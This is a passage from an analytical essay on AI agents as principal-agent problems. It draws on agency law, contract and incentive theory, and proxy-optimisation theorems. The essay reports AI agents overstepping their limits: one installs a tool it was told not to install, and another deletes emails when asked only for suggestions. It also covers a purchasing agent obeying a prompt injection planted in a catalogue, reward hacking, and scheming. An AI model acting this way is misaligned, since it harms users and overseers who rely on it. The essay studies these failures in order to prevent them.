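In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to judge whether the answer to a question would improve their decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but not help the agent choose, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice.

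During training, CLEAT returns to the same point in a conversation several times. In some runs the agent asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it otherwise would. The value of the question is the difference in the average result between the two sets of runs. A second, lightweight model learns to predict this value, and the agent later asks only if the prediction is above zero. CLEAT repeats the measurements as the agent improves, because a better agent may make more use of an answer or may need it less.

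With a model of four billion parameters, CLEAT had the highest average score in each of the ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on a travel task, where the best alternative scored 50.5%. At telling underspecified requests from complete ones, it scored 84.0%, compared with 77.5%. Two of its other leads were under one point, which is less than the variation between runs. A version trained to favour the most informative questions instead of the most useful ones did worse in two customer-service settings than a version with no such guidance. This supports the distinction in the flight example. But CLEAT has only been tested with simulated users, and its training depends on replaying the same conversation, which is hard to do with a live person.

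An assistant with a good memory often doesn't need to ask. *π-Bench* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each work with the agent over 20 sessions. Every task has *hidden intents*, which are requirements missing from the opening request that the agent could find in earlier sessions or files, or by asking. For example, the user may have settled on a file-naming convention in an earlier session. If the agent neither meets a hidden intent nor asks about it, the user eventually states it. *Proactivity* is the share of hidden intents that the agent meets or asks about before the user states them, and *completeness* is the share of the task's checkable requirements that it meets.

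Nine leading models from early 2026 scored between 43.1% and 67.0% on proactivity and between 52.1% and 67.6% on completeness. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest proactivity but scored 61.6% on completeness, so it did reasonable work but left the user to specify more. When the researchers removed related earlier sessions, the average proactivity of three models fell by 9.5 points and their completeness by only 2.5. Past sessions apparently did more to save the user from explaining things than to improve the finished work.

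π-Bench gives equal credit for a correct guess and a relevant question. Its proactivity score therefore cannot show whether an agent bothered the user needlessly, or took a risk when it should have asked.

### Implied authority and the duty of loyalty

The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, has long had rules for what a principal's instructions leave out. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare two such rules from American law with the training of AI systems.

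An agent has *implied authority* to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose you ask someone to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. They may choose the carrier. Choosing UPS at $95 over the postal service at $75 would probably be reasonable if the post has been unreliable lately. Spending $150 would not be, and the agent might have to pay the extra $50.

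The *duty of loyalty* requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit throughout the relationship. Suppose you send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill you $10,000 and keep the difference, even though you would be getting what you asked for at the price you named. Because of this duty, the principal does not have to list every way an agent might take advantage.

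Implied authority applies fairly well to AI agents. Riedl and Desai argue that training a model to follow instructions also makes it better at inferring what a request leaves out. The results can still be poor, as when a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The limits of implied authority can be unclear even to a human shopper. Just after an outbreak of bird flu, for example, a shopper asked to buy eggs at the best price must decide whether to pay a high price or go without.

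The comparison fails on enforcement, because a human agent who exceeds their authority may be held liable and software cannot be. Loyalty is also harder to secure, because the company that deploys an AI agent can give it instructions too. Suppose a user wants a phonograph for under $500, and the agent finds the same one at two prices within that budget. If the company has told the agent to favour the more expensive seller, the user still gets a suitable phonograph but may never hear of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Yet Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's rules for its models, as of February 2025, ranked the instructions of platforms and developers above those of users.

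Agency law also protects the third parties an agent deals with, such as sellers, who need to know whom the agent represents. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose this, and to be loyal to the user within the law. They worry less about accidents, partly because a bank can often reverse a mistaken purchase. That is reasonable for online shopping, which is their subject, but agents can also make mistakes that a bank can't reverse, such as deleting a database.

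### How far to follow the intention over the words

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. Applied to the manager's old reports, they could lead to quite different results:

| What the agent follows | What it might do with the reports | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Anything that counts as "cleaning up" | The words may not capture what she wants |
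| Expressed intentions | Archive them, because that is what she meant | What she means to do may be mistaken or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Delete them, because she has always deleted old reports | Many different preferences could explain the same behaviour |
| Informed preferences | Keep them at hand, because she would want that if she knew about next month's audit | Well-informed people can still want harmful things |
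| Interests | Keep the ones that protect her, even if she wants them gone | What is good for her may wrong someone else |
| Values | Keep the ones that other people have a right to see | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

The agent generally has to judge more for itself further down the table. Gabriel supports efforts to close what he calls the "instruction-intention gap", but doesn't think alignment should end there, because people can intend foolish or harmful things. He favours principles that combine some direction by the principal with limits on what the agent may do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since people click on many things that neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

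Hardly anyone argues that an agent should always follow instructions literally. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people choose imperfectly, a robot that infers and acts on their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. In the accounting identity, this advantage is a negative execution loss. It shrinks when the robot misjudges what the person cares about or how rational the person is. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should use judgement about when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

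One reason for an agent to stay close to the wording of an instruction is that this makes it predictable. Its manager can then learn from a bad result and word the next request better, without also having to guess what the agent thinks she wants. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to install a tool but decided that the tool's benefits were great enough to override the instruction.

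Consent is another reason to ask, even when the agent guesses correctly. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a few emails. All of them were unimportant, and Emily might have approved every change, but she had asked only for suggestions, so the decision was still hers.

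The benchmark contains 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing the task and 21.6% when it did not. Asking may have prevented some violations, because the simulated user refused any improper proposal. The rates may also differ because the agents that asked were more careful in general or had easier tasks.

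The limits of an agent's authority are particularly hard to infer from a broad request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that software enforce limits such as a spending ceiling, and warns against assuming that an action is permitted just because it is technically possible.

These arguments count most heavily against inferences that expand what the agent does. The manager can later delete a report that the agent wrongly inferred she wanted to keep, but an agent that wrongly infers she also wants last month's reports deleted exceeds her request and may do permanent damage. A sensible rule might therefore let an agent rely on inference when it holds back or chooses among actions it clearly has permission to take, and require it to ask before going further. This rule would probably have saved Baude's notes and Emily's emails. It works less well when holding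 back is the more harmful mistake, as with the personal data that the company had to erase.

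## How principal-agent theory explains the gap

An agent may know exactly what the principal wants and still do something else. Economists have studied this mostly among people, who usually do it because they have interests of their own. An employee may want to go home on time, and a manager may prefer a grander office to a larger dividend for shareholders. Principal-agent theory explains why even a careful principal tolerates some of the gap, and why rewarding good results can widen it. It is less clear how much of the theory applies to AI agents, which have no salary or free time.

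### Agency costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. They were mainly interested in managers who run a business with other people's money. They divide the cost of this relationship into three parts. *Monitoring costs* are what the principal spends to watch and control the agent, including through budget limits and operating rules. *Bonding costs* are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for instance by guaranteeing compensation for any harm. *Residual loss* is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

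Suppose a perfect new kitchen would be worth 100 to a homeowner, and a builder left alone would deliver one worth 60. Inspections costing 10 raise this to 85, and a guarantee that costs the builder 5 raises it to 93, leaving a shortfall of 7. The agency costs are then 10 + 5 + 7 = 22, compared with 40 if nobody takes precautions. If a further inspection would cost 8 and recover only 4, the homeowner is better off accepting the shortfall.

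The whole gap here is 7 under the accounting identity, which includes only the value of outcomes. Eliminating the gap would require the extra inspection, which would leave the principal worse off. The 7 is a specification loss if the builder exploits a loophole in the contract, and an execution loss if the builder breaks the contract.

### Hidden action

Principals have to monitor because they usually see the result but not the work behind it. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) models an agent whose effort combines with luck to produce a payoff. If the principal could observe the effort, the contract could require the right amount and pay a fixed wage. When the principal sees only the payoff, a fixed wage gives the agent no reason to make an effort they dislike, so pay has to vary with the payoff. The agent then bears some of the risk, and a cautious agent will want higher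 average pay in return.

In one example, a repairman's unseen effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. The repairman puts in half as much effort under the best contract based on running time as under the best contract based on effort itself.

Holmström also proves that any additional information about the agent's action is valuable, however imperfect, as long as it adds to what can be inferred from the payoff. Holmström (2016) illustrates this condition with insurance in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. Suppose a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the amount of damage. The amount of damage then provides no information about the precautions, so the householder should pay a fixed sum after any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest.

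An AI agent doesn't need compensation for bad luck, so that part of the theory has little bearing on it. The point about information is more relevant. In AM-Bench, for example, some violations of restrictions appeared only in the log of the agent's actions, so a reward based on the agent's reports would not have accounted for them.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) model an agent who has several tasks, or one task with several aspects, and study how pay for one affects the others. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time developing students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which standardised tests do not measure.

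In the model, if teaching basic skills and teaching harder ones compete for the teacher's attention, a stronger reward for test scores draws effort away from the harder skills. If teaching basic skills makes the harder ones easier to teach, the reward is more useful than it would be for basic skills alone.

The best reward for a measurable task can be none. Suppose the homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. The job is worthless without some of these. The builder is content to work eight hours a day without extra pay, and cares about the total hours but not how they are divided among tasks.

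On a fixed wage, the builder works the eight hours and has no reason to refuse the homeowner's preferred balance between speed and care. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, only speed earns extra pay, so the builder spends all eight hours on it and the job is worthless. A penalty for speed would lead the builder to ignore the schedule. The fixed wage is therefore better, even though the homeowner can measure speed and the builder would respond to a bonus.

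This result holds even if the builder isn't afraid of risk, but only if the builder is completely indifferent between speed and care. A builder who took some pride in careful work would not give it up for an extra penny. Holmström's lecture also covers a milder case, in which two tasks compete for time but aren't perfect substitutes. The best bonus for the easily measured task is then lower than it would be if that were the only task, but not necessarily zero.

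A principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. Holmström and Milgrom add that employers can forbid competing activities or give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

A performance measure can be perfectly precise and still mislead. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. *Risk* comes from noise that the agent can't control, and *distortion* is a mismatch between what raises the measure and what the principal values. In a simple example from Holmström, two activities raise the measure equally, but only one is worth anything.

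Let the two activities be selling and padding. Each unit of selling is worth 1 to the principal, and e units of either activity cost the agent e²/2 in effort, for which the principal must ultimately pay.

- If the principal pays 1 per measured unit, the agent does one unit of each activity. The selling is worth 1 and the effort costs 1, so nothing is left.
- If the principal pays 0.5, the agent does half a unit of each. The selling is worth 0.5 and the effort costs 0.25, which leaves 0.25.
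- If the measure counted only selling, paying 1 would leave 0.5.

More data would not help here, because the measure contains no noise. The American bank Wells Fargo had a similar problem when it set its branch managers demanding sales targets and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts existed, so the count was accurate. According to figures Holmström cites, these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. An automated software test suite can be as repeatable and as distorted as the bank's count.

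### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

A *complete contingent contract*, which states what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, would remove the homeowner's difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that economists and lawyers have long regarded such contracts as impossible in practice. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits exceptions that both sides assume, such as that the seller need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

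They argue that a reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons:

| Why contracts leave things out | The counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The designer overlooks a side effect |
| Working out and drafting terms takes effort | Engineering a fuller reward takes effort |
| A court could not observe or verify some things | No known method can teach the system some things |
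| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap |
| One party gains by keeping quiet | The designer withholds information on purpose, or a powerful system protects its existing reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Designers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract. That might mean rewarding a measurable goal less strongly than they could. For example, rewarding a self-driving car for arriving quickly is fairly easy, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. A weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall.

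People also manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply terms that the contract leaves out. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If it is rewarded only for moving boxes, it will ignore the vase. A person whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or at least some embarrassment.

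"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" conjectures that any robust solution to AI alignment will have to draw on the outside sources that fill gaps in human contracts, such as social norms and law. If a robot is told to carry boxes across a room and a vase stands in its path, its designers can't simply add a rule about vases, because the right action depends on the situation. Nobody will care if the vase breaks when the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

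The human carrier both knows the norms and has a reason to respect them. Language models have since learned much of this knowledge from human writing, which is partly why they can often infer an agent's implied authority. It is less certain that they have a reason to respect the norms, as the BARC-Bench results on social norms suggest.

### A model of AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn multitask theory into a model of AI agents. They set out to prove that an agent optimised under an incomplete evaluation will always neglect what the evaluation misses. Their model has five axioms:

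1. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort, such as computing time.
5. Each tool the agent can use adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does some fixed share of the pairs of tools, because an agent can also go wrong in combining them.

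Each dimension has a true weight w, which is its value to the principal. If the evaluation covers the dimension, it also has a reward weight r. The agent behaves as if each dimension had an *effective weight* that mixes the two:

**Evaluated dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w**

**Unevaluated dimension: (1 − λ)w**

The number λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, expresses how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's own aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. They assume only that the agent's behaviour fits such weights, not that the agent actually contains them. Extra effort on a dimension always improves it, but by less and less.

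The paper's main proposition is that the agent puts less effort into every unevaluated dimension than the principal would want, provided that every dimension gets some effort. A dimension's *distortion index* is its effective weight divided by its true weight. The index is 1 − λ for every unevaluated dimension and higher for every evaluated one. The agent shifts effort towards dimensions with a higher index, and since the effort budget is fixed, the unevaluated dimensions lose effort. The principal has only one ideal division of effort, so the new division must be worth less to the principal.

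In a simple numerical example, a principal values two qualities equally, each with a true weight of 1, but the evaluation covers only the first, with a reward weight of 1. The output on each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 100. The ideal split is 50 on each, which is worth √50 + √50 ≈ 14.14 to the principal.

If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. Because each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1 and 0.25. It spends 80 on the first quality and 20 on the second, and the work is worth √80 + √20 = 13.42.

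| λ | Effort on the evaluated quality | Effort on the other | Value of the work | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 44.8 | 14.12 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 10.95 | 22.6 |

As λ rises from 0 to 0.5, output on the evaluated quality rises from 7.07 to 8.94, but the work becomes slightly worse. A principal who looked only at the evaluation would think the work had improved by about a quarter.

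### Testing the model

Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion inevitable, but it is inevitable only if λ is above zero, which their third axiom assumes. They defend the axiom by arguing that no alignment training could work if evaluation had no effect on agents. That is true of training, but λ describes the finished agent. Training could in principle work so well that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone evaluates it, and then λ and the loss would both be zero. Wang and Huang rule this out by assumption and don't show that it can't happen. Even an inevitable loss may be tiny, as it is when λ is 0.1.

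The second axiom also has a problem. In Wang and Huang's model, the principal's own valuation is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. An evaluator who judged the work as a whole and gave every quality its true weight in a single mark would therefore lead the agent to the ideal division of effort at any value of λ. Wang and Huang argue that a single mark discards the most information because it has only one dimension. But the damage comes from qualities that affect the mark too little or too much, however many numbers the evaluation produces. Real evaluators do leave things out, so the proposition still describes a real danger, but it comes from flawed evaluation rather than from finite evaluation as such.

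Wang and Huang make a more practical error about the distortion index, which they want designers to use to predict an agent's weak spots before deployment. In part of their first corollary, they claim that an evaluated quality with an index below 1 will receive less than the ideal effort. The two-quality example contradicts this. With λ at 0.5 and the reward weight reduced to 0.9, the index for the evaluated quality is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95. The effective weights are 0.95 and 0.5, so the agent's effort on that quality is about 78, far above the ideal of 50.

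The corollary fails because it compares the index with 1. Doubling every effective weight would leave the agent's choices unchanged, so an index matters only in relation to the others. In this example, the threshold between too little and too much effort is about 0.76. When the evaluation covers only one of two qualities, that quality always receives too much effort, however small its reward. A designer who trusted the corollary might raise that reward, which would make the distortion worse.

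The fifth axiom leads to a second result, about agents with many tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions of quality, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation team that covers five dimensions per tool would cover at most 50 of the 55 dimensions with 10 tools, and at most 500 of the 5,050 with 100 tools. As the number of tools grows, the share covered falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number.

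Falling coverage is not enough to support Wang and Huang's inference that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit as agents gain tools. Suppose the evaluation covers only one of 100 equally valued qualities, with λ still at 0.5, the reward weight at 1 and the budget at 100. Coverage falls from 50% in the earlier example to 1%, but the loss also falls, from 5.1% to 0.5%, because a modest reward on one quality in a hundred doesn't pull much effort away from the rest.

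But if the reward weight on that one quality is 100, the agent spends 99% of its effort there and the loss is about 80%. The danger of adding tools therefore depends on how strongly the evaluation rewards the part it covers, which the axioms do not specify. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation does not cover, which could help determine how large the danger is.

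### Agents without interests of their own

In the economic models, the problem comes from the agent's own preferences. In Holmström's model, for example, the agent dislikes effort. Holmström and Milgrom note that if the principal and agent shared the same objective, a contract without incentives would produce the best outcome. The theory might therefore not seem to apply to an AI agent with no preferences of its own.

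*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that residual loss still remains. In its hypothetical example, a purchasing agent can place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review.

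The agent gains nothing from these losses. Darapaneni and colleagues attribute such losses to incomplete written objectives, to information the agent has but the principal doesn't, and to hidden action, since the principal sees the orders but not the reasoning behind them. In their view, incentive pay can't help, so the remaining remedies are monitoring and built-in limits on what the agent can do.

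They also offer a simple model of how much to monitor. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β a measure of how far errors spread when other actions go unreviewed too. The expected cost per action is:

**T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)**

With β at 1.5, if the harm is 30% of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is to leave about 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 80% of that cost, the share left unreviewed drops to about 8%, and once the harm exceeds the cost, the cheapest policy is to review everything. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, because nobody has estimated the harm or the spread of errors for real agents.

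Incentives can influence AI agents during training, when developers reward the model, and multitask theory applies most directly at that stage. Someone who uses the finished agent usually can't change its rewards and has to rely on instructions, restrictions and checks. Employers are often in a similar position. Holmström observes that most employees receive fixed pay and that firms direct their work largely through job assignments and rules.

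Other recent work also separates agency loss from selfishness. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats agency loss as the AI counterpart of residual loss and notes that an agent can diverge from its principal without psychological self-interest. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examines whether a personal AI agent recommends more expensive options to richer users who never asked for this. It treats the agent as a function that turns context and prices into recommendations, so the test does not require the agent to have intentions or even a utility function. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further, arguing that misaligned goals and unequal information among AI agents are structurally equivalent to agency loss in economics, and that this helps explain why some agents scheme.

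LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, even among people. They are not sufficient because a principal who has the same information as the agent can, in theory, write a contract that makes good behaviour worthwhile for an agent with quite different goals. They are not necessary because an agent who shares the principal's goals can still do the wrong thing when the two have different information. AI differs in one way, in his view, because an AI system has only the objectives that people give it. People can't specify these completely, so the specification itself can create a conflict.

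The claim that conflict is not sufficient fits Holmström's analysis, in which the problem disappears if the principal can observe the agent's effort. Whether conflict is necessary depends on how broadly one defines the problem. Jensen and Meckling thought that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, so on their view an honest mistake by a well-meaning agent can count, but in the narrower incentive models it does not. The principal loses the same amount whether the cause is a mistake or a conflict, but the remedies differ. Better incentives would do little for a purchasing agent that believes a false web page, while controlling what it reads or making it check prices elsewhere might have prevented all forty orders.

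### What the economic models leave out

Economists have written less about the failures that worry AI safety researchers most. They nearly always model a principal who knows every action open to the agent and is unsure only which one the agent will take. Baude, by contrast, presumably never considered that an agent renumbering pages might delete his syllabus. An economist could write a model in which the principal overlooks a harmful action that the agent prefers, but the harm would then follow directly from the assumption, and nobody could use the model to estimate how likely the oversight is.

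Most of the models also assume that the principal is at least as capable as the agent and that someone can enforce the contract. Both assumptions become less safe as AI systems improve. Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse a conclusion. For example, the case for paying the builder a fixed wage reverses if the builder has a little professional pride. The modest losses in most of these models are therefore not reassuring. The models are more useful for everyday delegation, where the principal knows roughly what could go wrong and has to decide what to reward, what to forbid and how often to check.

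Wang and Huang's main model is limited in a similar way. Its agent uses the whole budget to improve the work, so it never stops early, and the worst it can do to an unevaluated quality is ignore it. In the two-quality example, the value of the work cannot fall below 10, however strong the incentive from the evaluation. The model therefore doesn't cover an agent that deletes files to finish sooner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems on incomplete objectives address the case in which optimisation leaves the principal worse off than before the agent started.

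## Why optimising an incomplete objective can end worse than it began

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent that starts work in a world that may already be in good shape. Unlike the agent in Wang and Huang's model, this one can use up the parts of the world that its objective leaves out to improve the parts that the objective includes.

### A world with limited resources

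The model describes the world by L attributes, and the principal's utility rises when any of them rises. Every attribute uses a limited resource, so once the resource runs out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The principal can act only through the agent, and gives it a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants. The proxy includes fewer than L attributes. The agent keeps changing the world to bring the proxy as close as it can to its highest feasible value. The model contains no measurement error or disobedience, so any harm from omitting attributes is a specification loss.

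In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation platform care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100, a cap that represents limited user attention and screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement.

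Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The squares already total 100. If the agent raises revenue and engagement equally, and lowers the other two equally to make room, the platform changes as follows:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
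| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, each point of revenue gained lowers diversity by about a seventh of a point. When all four attributes reach 5, each further point of revenue lowers diversity by one point, and by the time revenue reaches 7, by seven points. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 1% and utility falls by 12%.

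### Why an early gain is no evidence that continuing is safe

Utility rises with the proxy until utility peaks at 20. A designer who checked both before the peak would find that they agreed every time, but each check would show only the rate of exchange at that moment. The proxy keeps rising smoothly through the peak, so a designer who watches only the proxy gets no warning.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a large reward model (a network that scores answers) in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a smaller model's score, the large model's score for those answers rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward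 Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

A proxy can fail in ways other than omission. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward model compresses complicated human aims into a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one might score the same. Strong optimisation then pushes a model towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is least reliable.

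*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to make the outcome worse, so developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. This is convincing when the designer cannot measure the true objective. But researchers who have a trusted judge of that objective can estimate how far they can optimise a proxy before the outcome gets worse.

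Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such an estimate for a proxy that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. The largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

**√min{K, log M}**

M is the number of comparisons, and K measures how far optimisation moves the model from its original behaviour. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the model further does not increase the achievable gain and risks overoptimising the proxy.

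Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge in their experiments, with proxies of between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. As they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the best gain closely followed √log M, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The gain therefore grows slowly with more data, since a 500-fold increase in M raises √log M by only about 40%. The platform's designers could use this method to protect well-being only if they found a judge that could recognise it.

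### What the theorems prove

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states that if the agent's changes to the world reach a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose well-being ended above its lowest value. The agent could then lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise revenue. This would increase the proxy, so the state was not final.

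An ending of this kind can still be better than the beginning. If all four attributes had started at 1, with plenty of unused resource, utility would have risen from 4 to 14.1.

The second theorem, on losses without limit, requires that for any level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that an agent can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

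The main part of the proof extends the earlier argument. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy value. Lowering an unmentioned attribute of that state slightly and raising a mentioned one gives a state with a higher proxy value than any state worth u or more, so the new state must be worth less than u. An agent that pushes the proxy towards its maximum must eventually exceed that highest value too, and its state will then also be worth less than u.

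The platform example can't show an unlimited loss. A negative number has a positive square, so lowering well-being below 0 would use up resources, but under the theorem's assumptions, lowering an attribute always frees resources.

Suppose revenue and well-being on a platform can total at most 10. Each point of either above zero adds 1 to utility, and each point below zero subtracts 2. An even split gives a utility of 10. An agent that maximises only revenue will push well-being down to its floor. If the floor is 0, revenue reaches 10 and utility stays at 10. If the floor is −10, revenue reaches 20 and utility falls to 0. If the floor is −100, revenue reaches 110 and utility falls to −90.

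### When the assumptions fail

The theorems assume that all the attributes compete for resources. Suppose revenue and engagement had their own budget, which limited the sum of their squares to 50. The agent could then raise both to 5 and leave diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 24. It would gain nothing by lowering them, though it might still damage them by accident. Well-being would be safer if revenue depended on it, for instance because unhappy users leave.

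For the outcome to end worse than it began, the trade-offs must also get worse as the agent continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, and show that losses can be unlimited if sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical conditions hold. If the platform's four attributes instead shared a simple budget of 16 points, every exchange would be one for one, and utility would stay at 16 however far the agent went.

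Limiting how far the agent optimises can also prevent the harm. On the path in the table, the principal gains if the agent stops at any point before revenue and engagement reach 7. Raising the floors on diversity and well-being has a similar effect. With floors of 4, the agent would finish with a utility of 19.7, and any floor above 1 would leave the principal better off than at the start. A crude minimum can therefore prevent much of the damage, but only if someone realises which attributes need one.

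The assumptions fit a recommendation system fairly well, because attention given to one kind of content isn't available for another, but they fit Baude's lost syllabus poorly, because deleting lecture notes doesn't help an agent renumber pages.

### Limiting impact and updating the objective

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to stop the agent from changing any attribute missing from its objective. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, every gain in the proxy then raises utility. But on the original platform this rule would prevent any improvement, because diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units, and the other 2 are already divided optimally between revenue and engagement. If diversity and well-being had started at 5, the agent could have raised revenue and engagement from 1 to 5, and utility from 12 to 20. The rule is also hard to implement,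 because it probably has to cover many attributes, some of them unknown.

Another remedy is for the principal to update the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the agent off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the principal could react. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers unmentioned attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

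With an efficient agent, the principal should mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy, so that any small gain in the proxy raises utility. The principal can keep updating the proxy in this way as long as the agent changes the world slowly enough for the updates to keep up. On the platform, attributes with lower values have higher sensitivity, so the principal would mention revenue and engagement at first and stop the agent when all four attributes reached 5.

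This method can stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at 7.21, for a utility of 19.2. If the principal mentions only revenue and engagement, the agent might take resources from diversity instead of well-being, and utility would fall.

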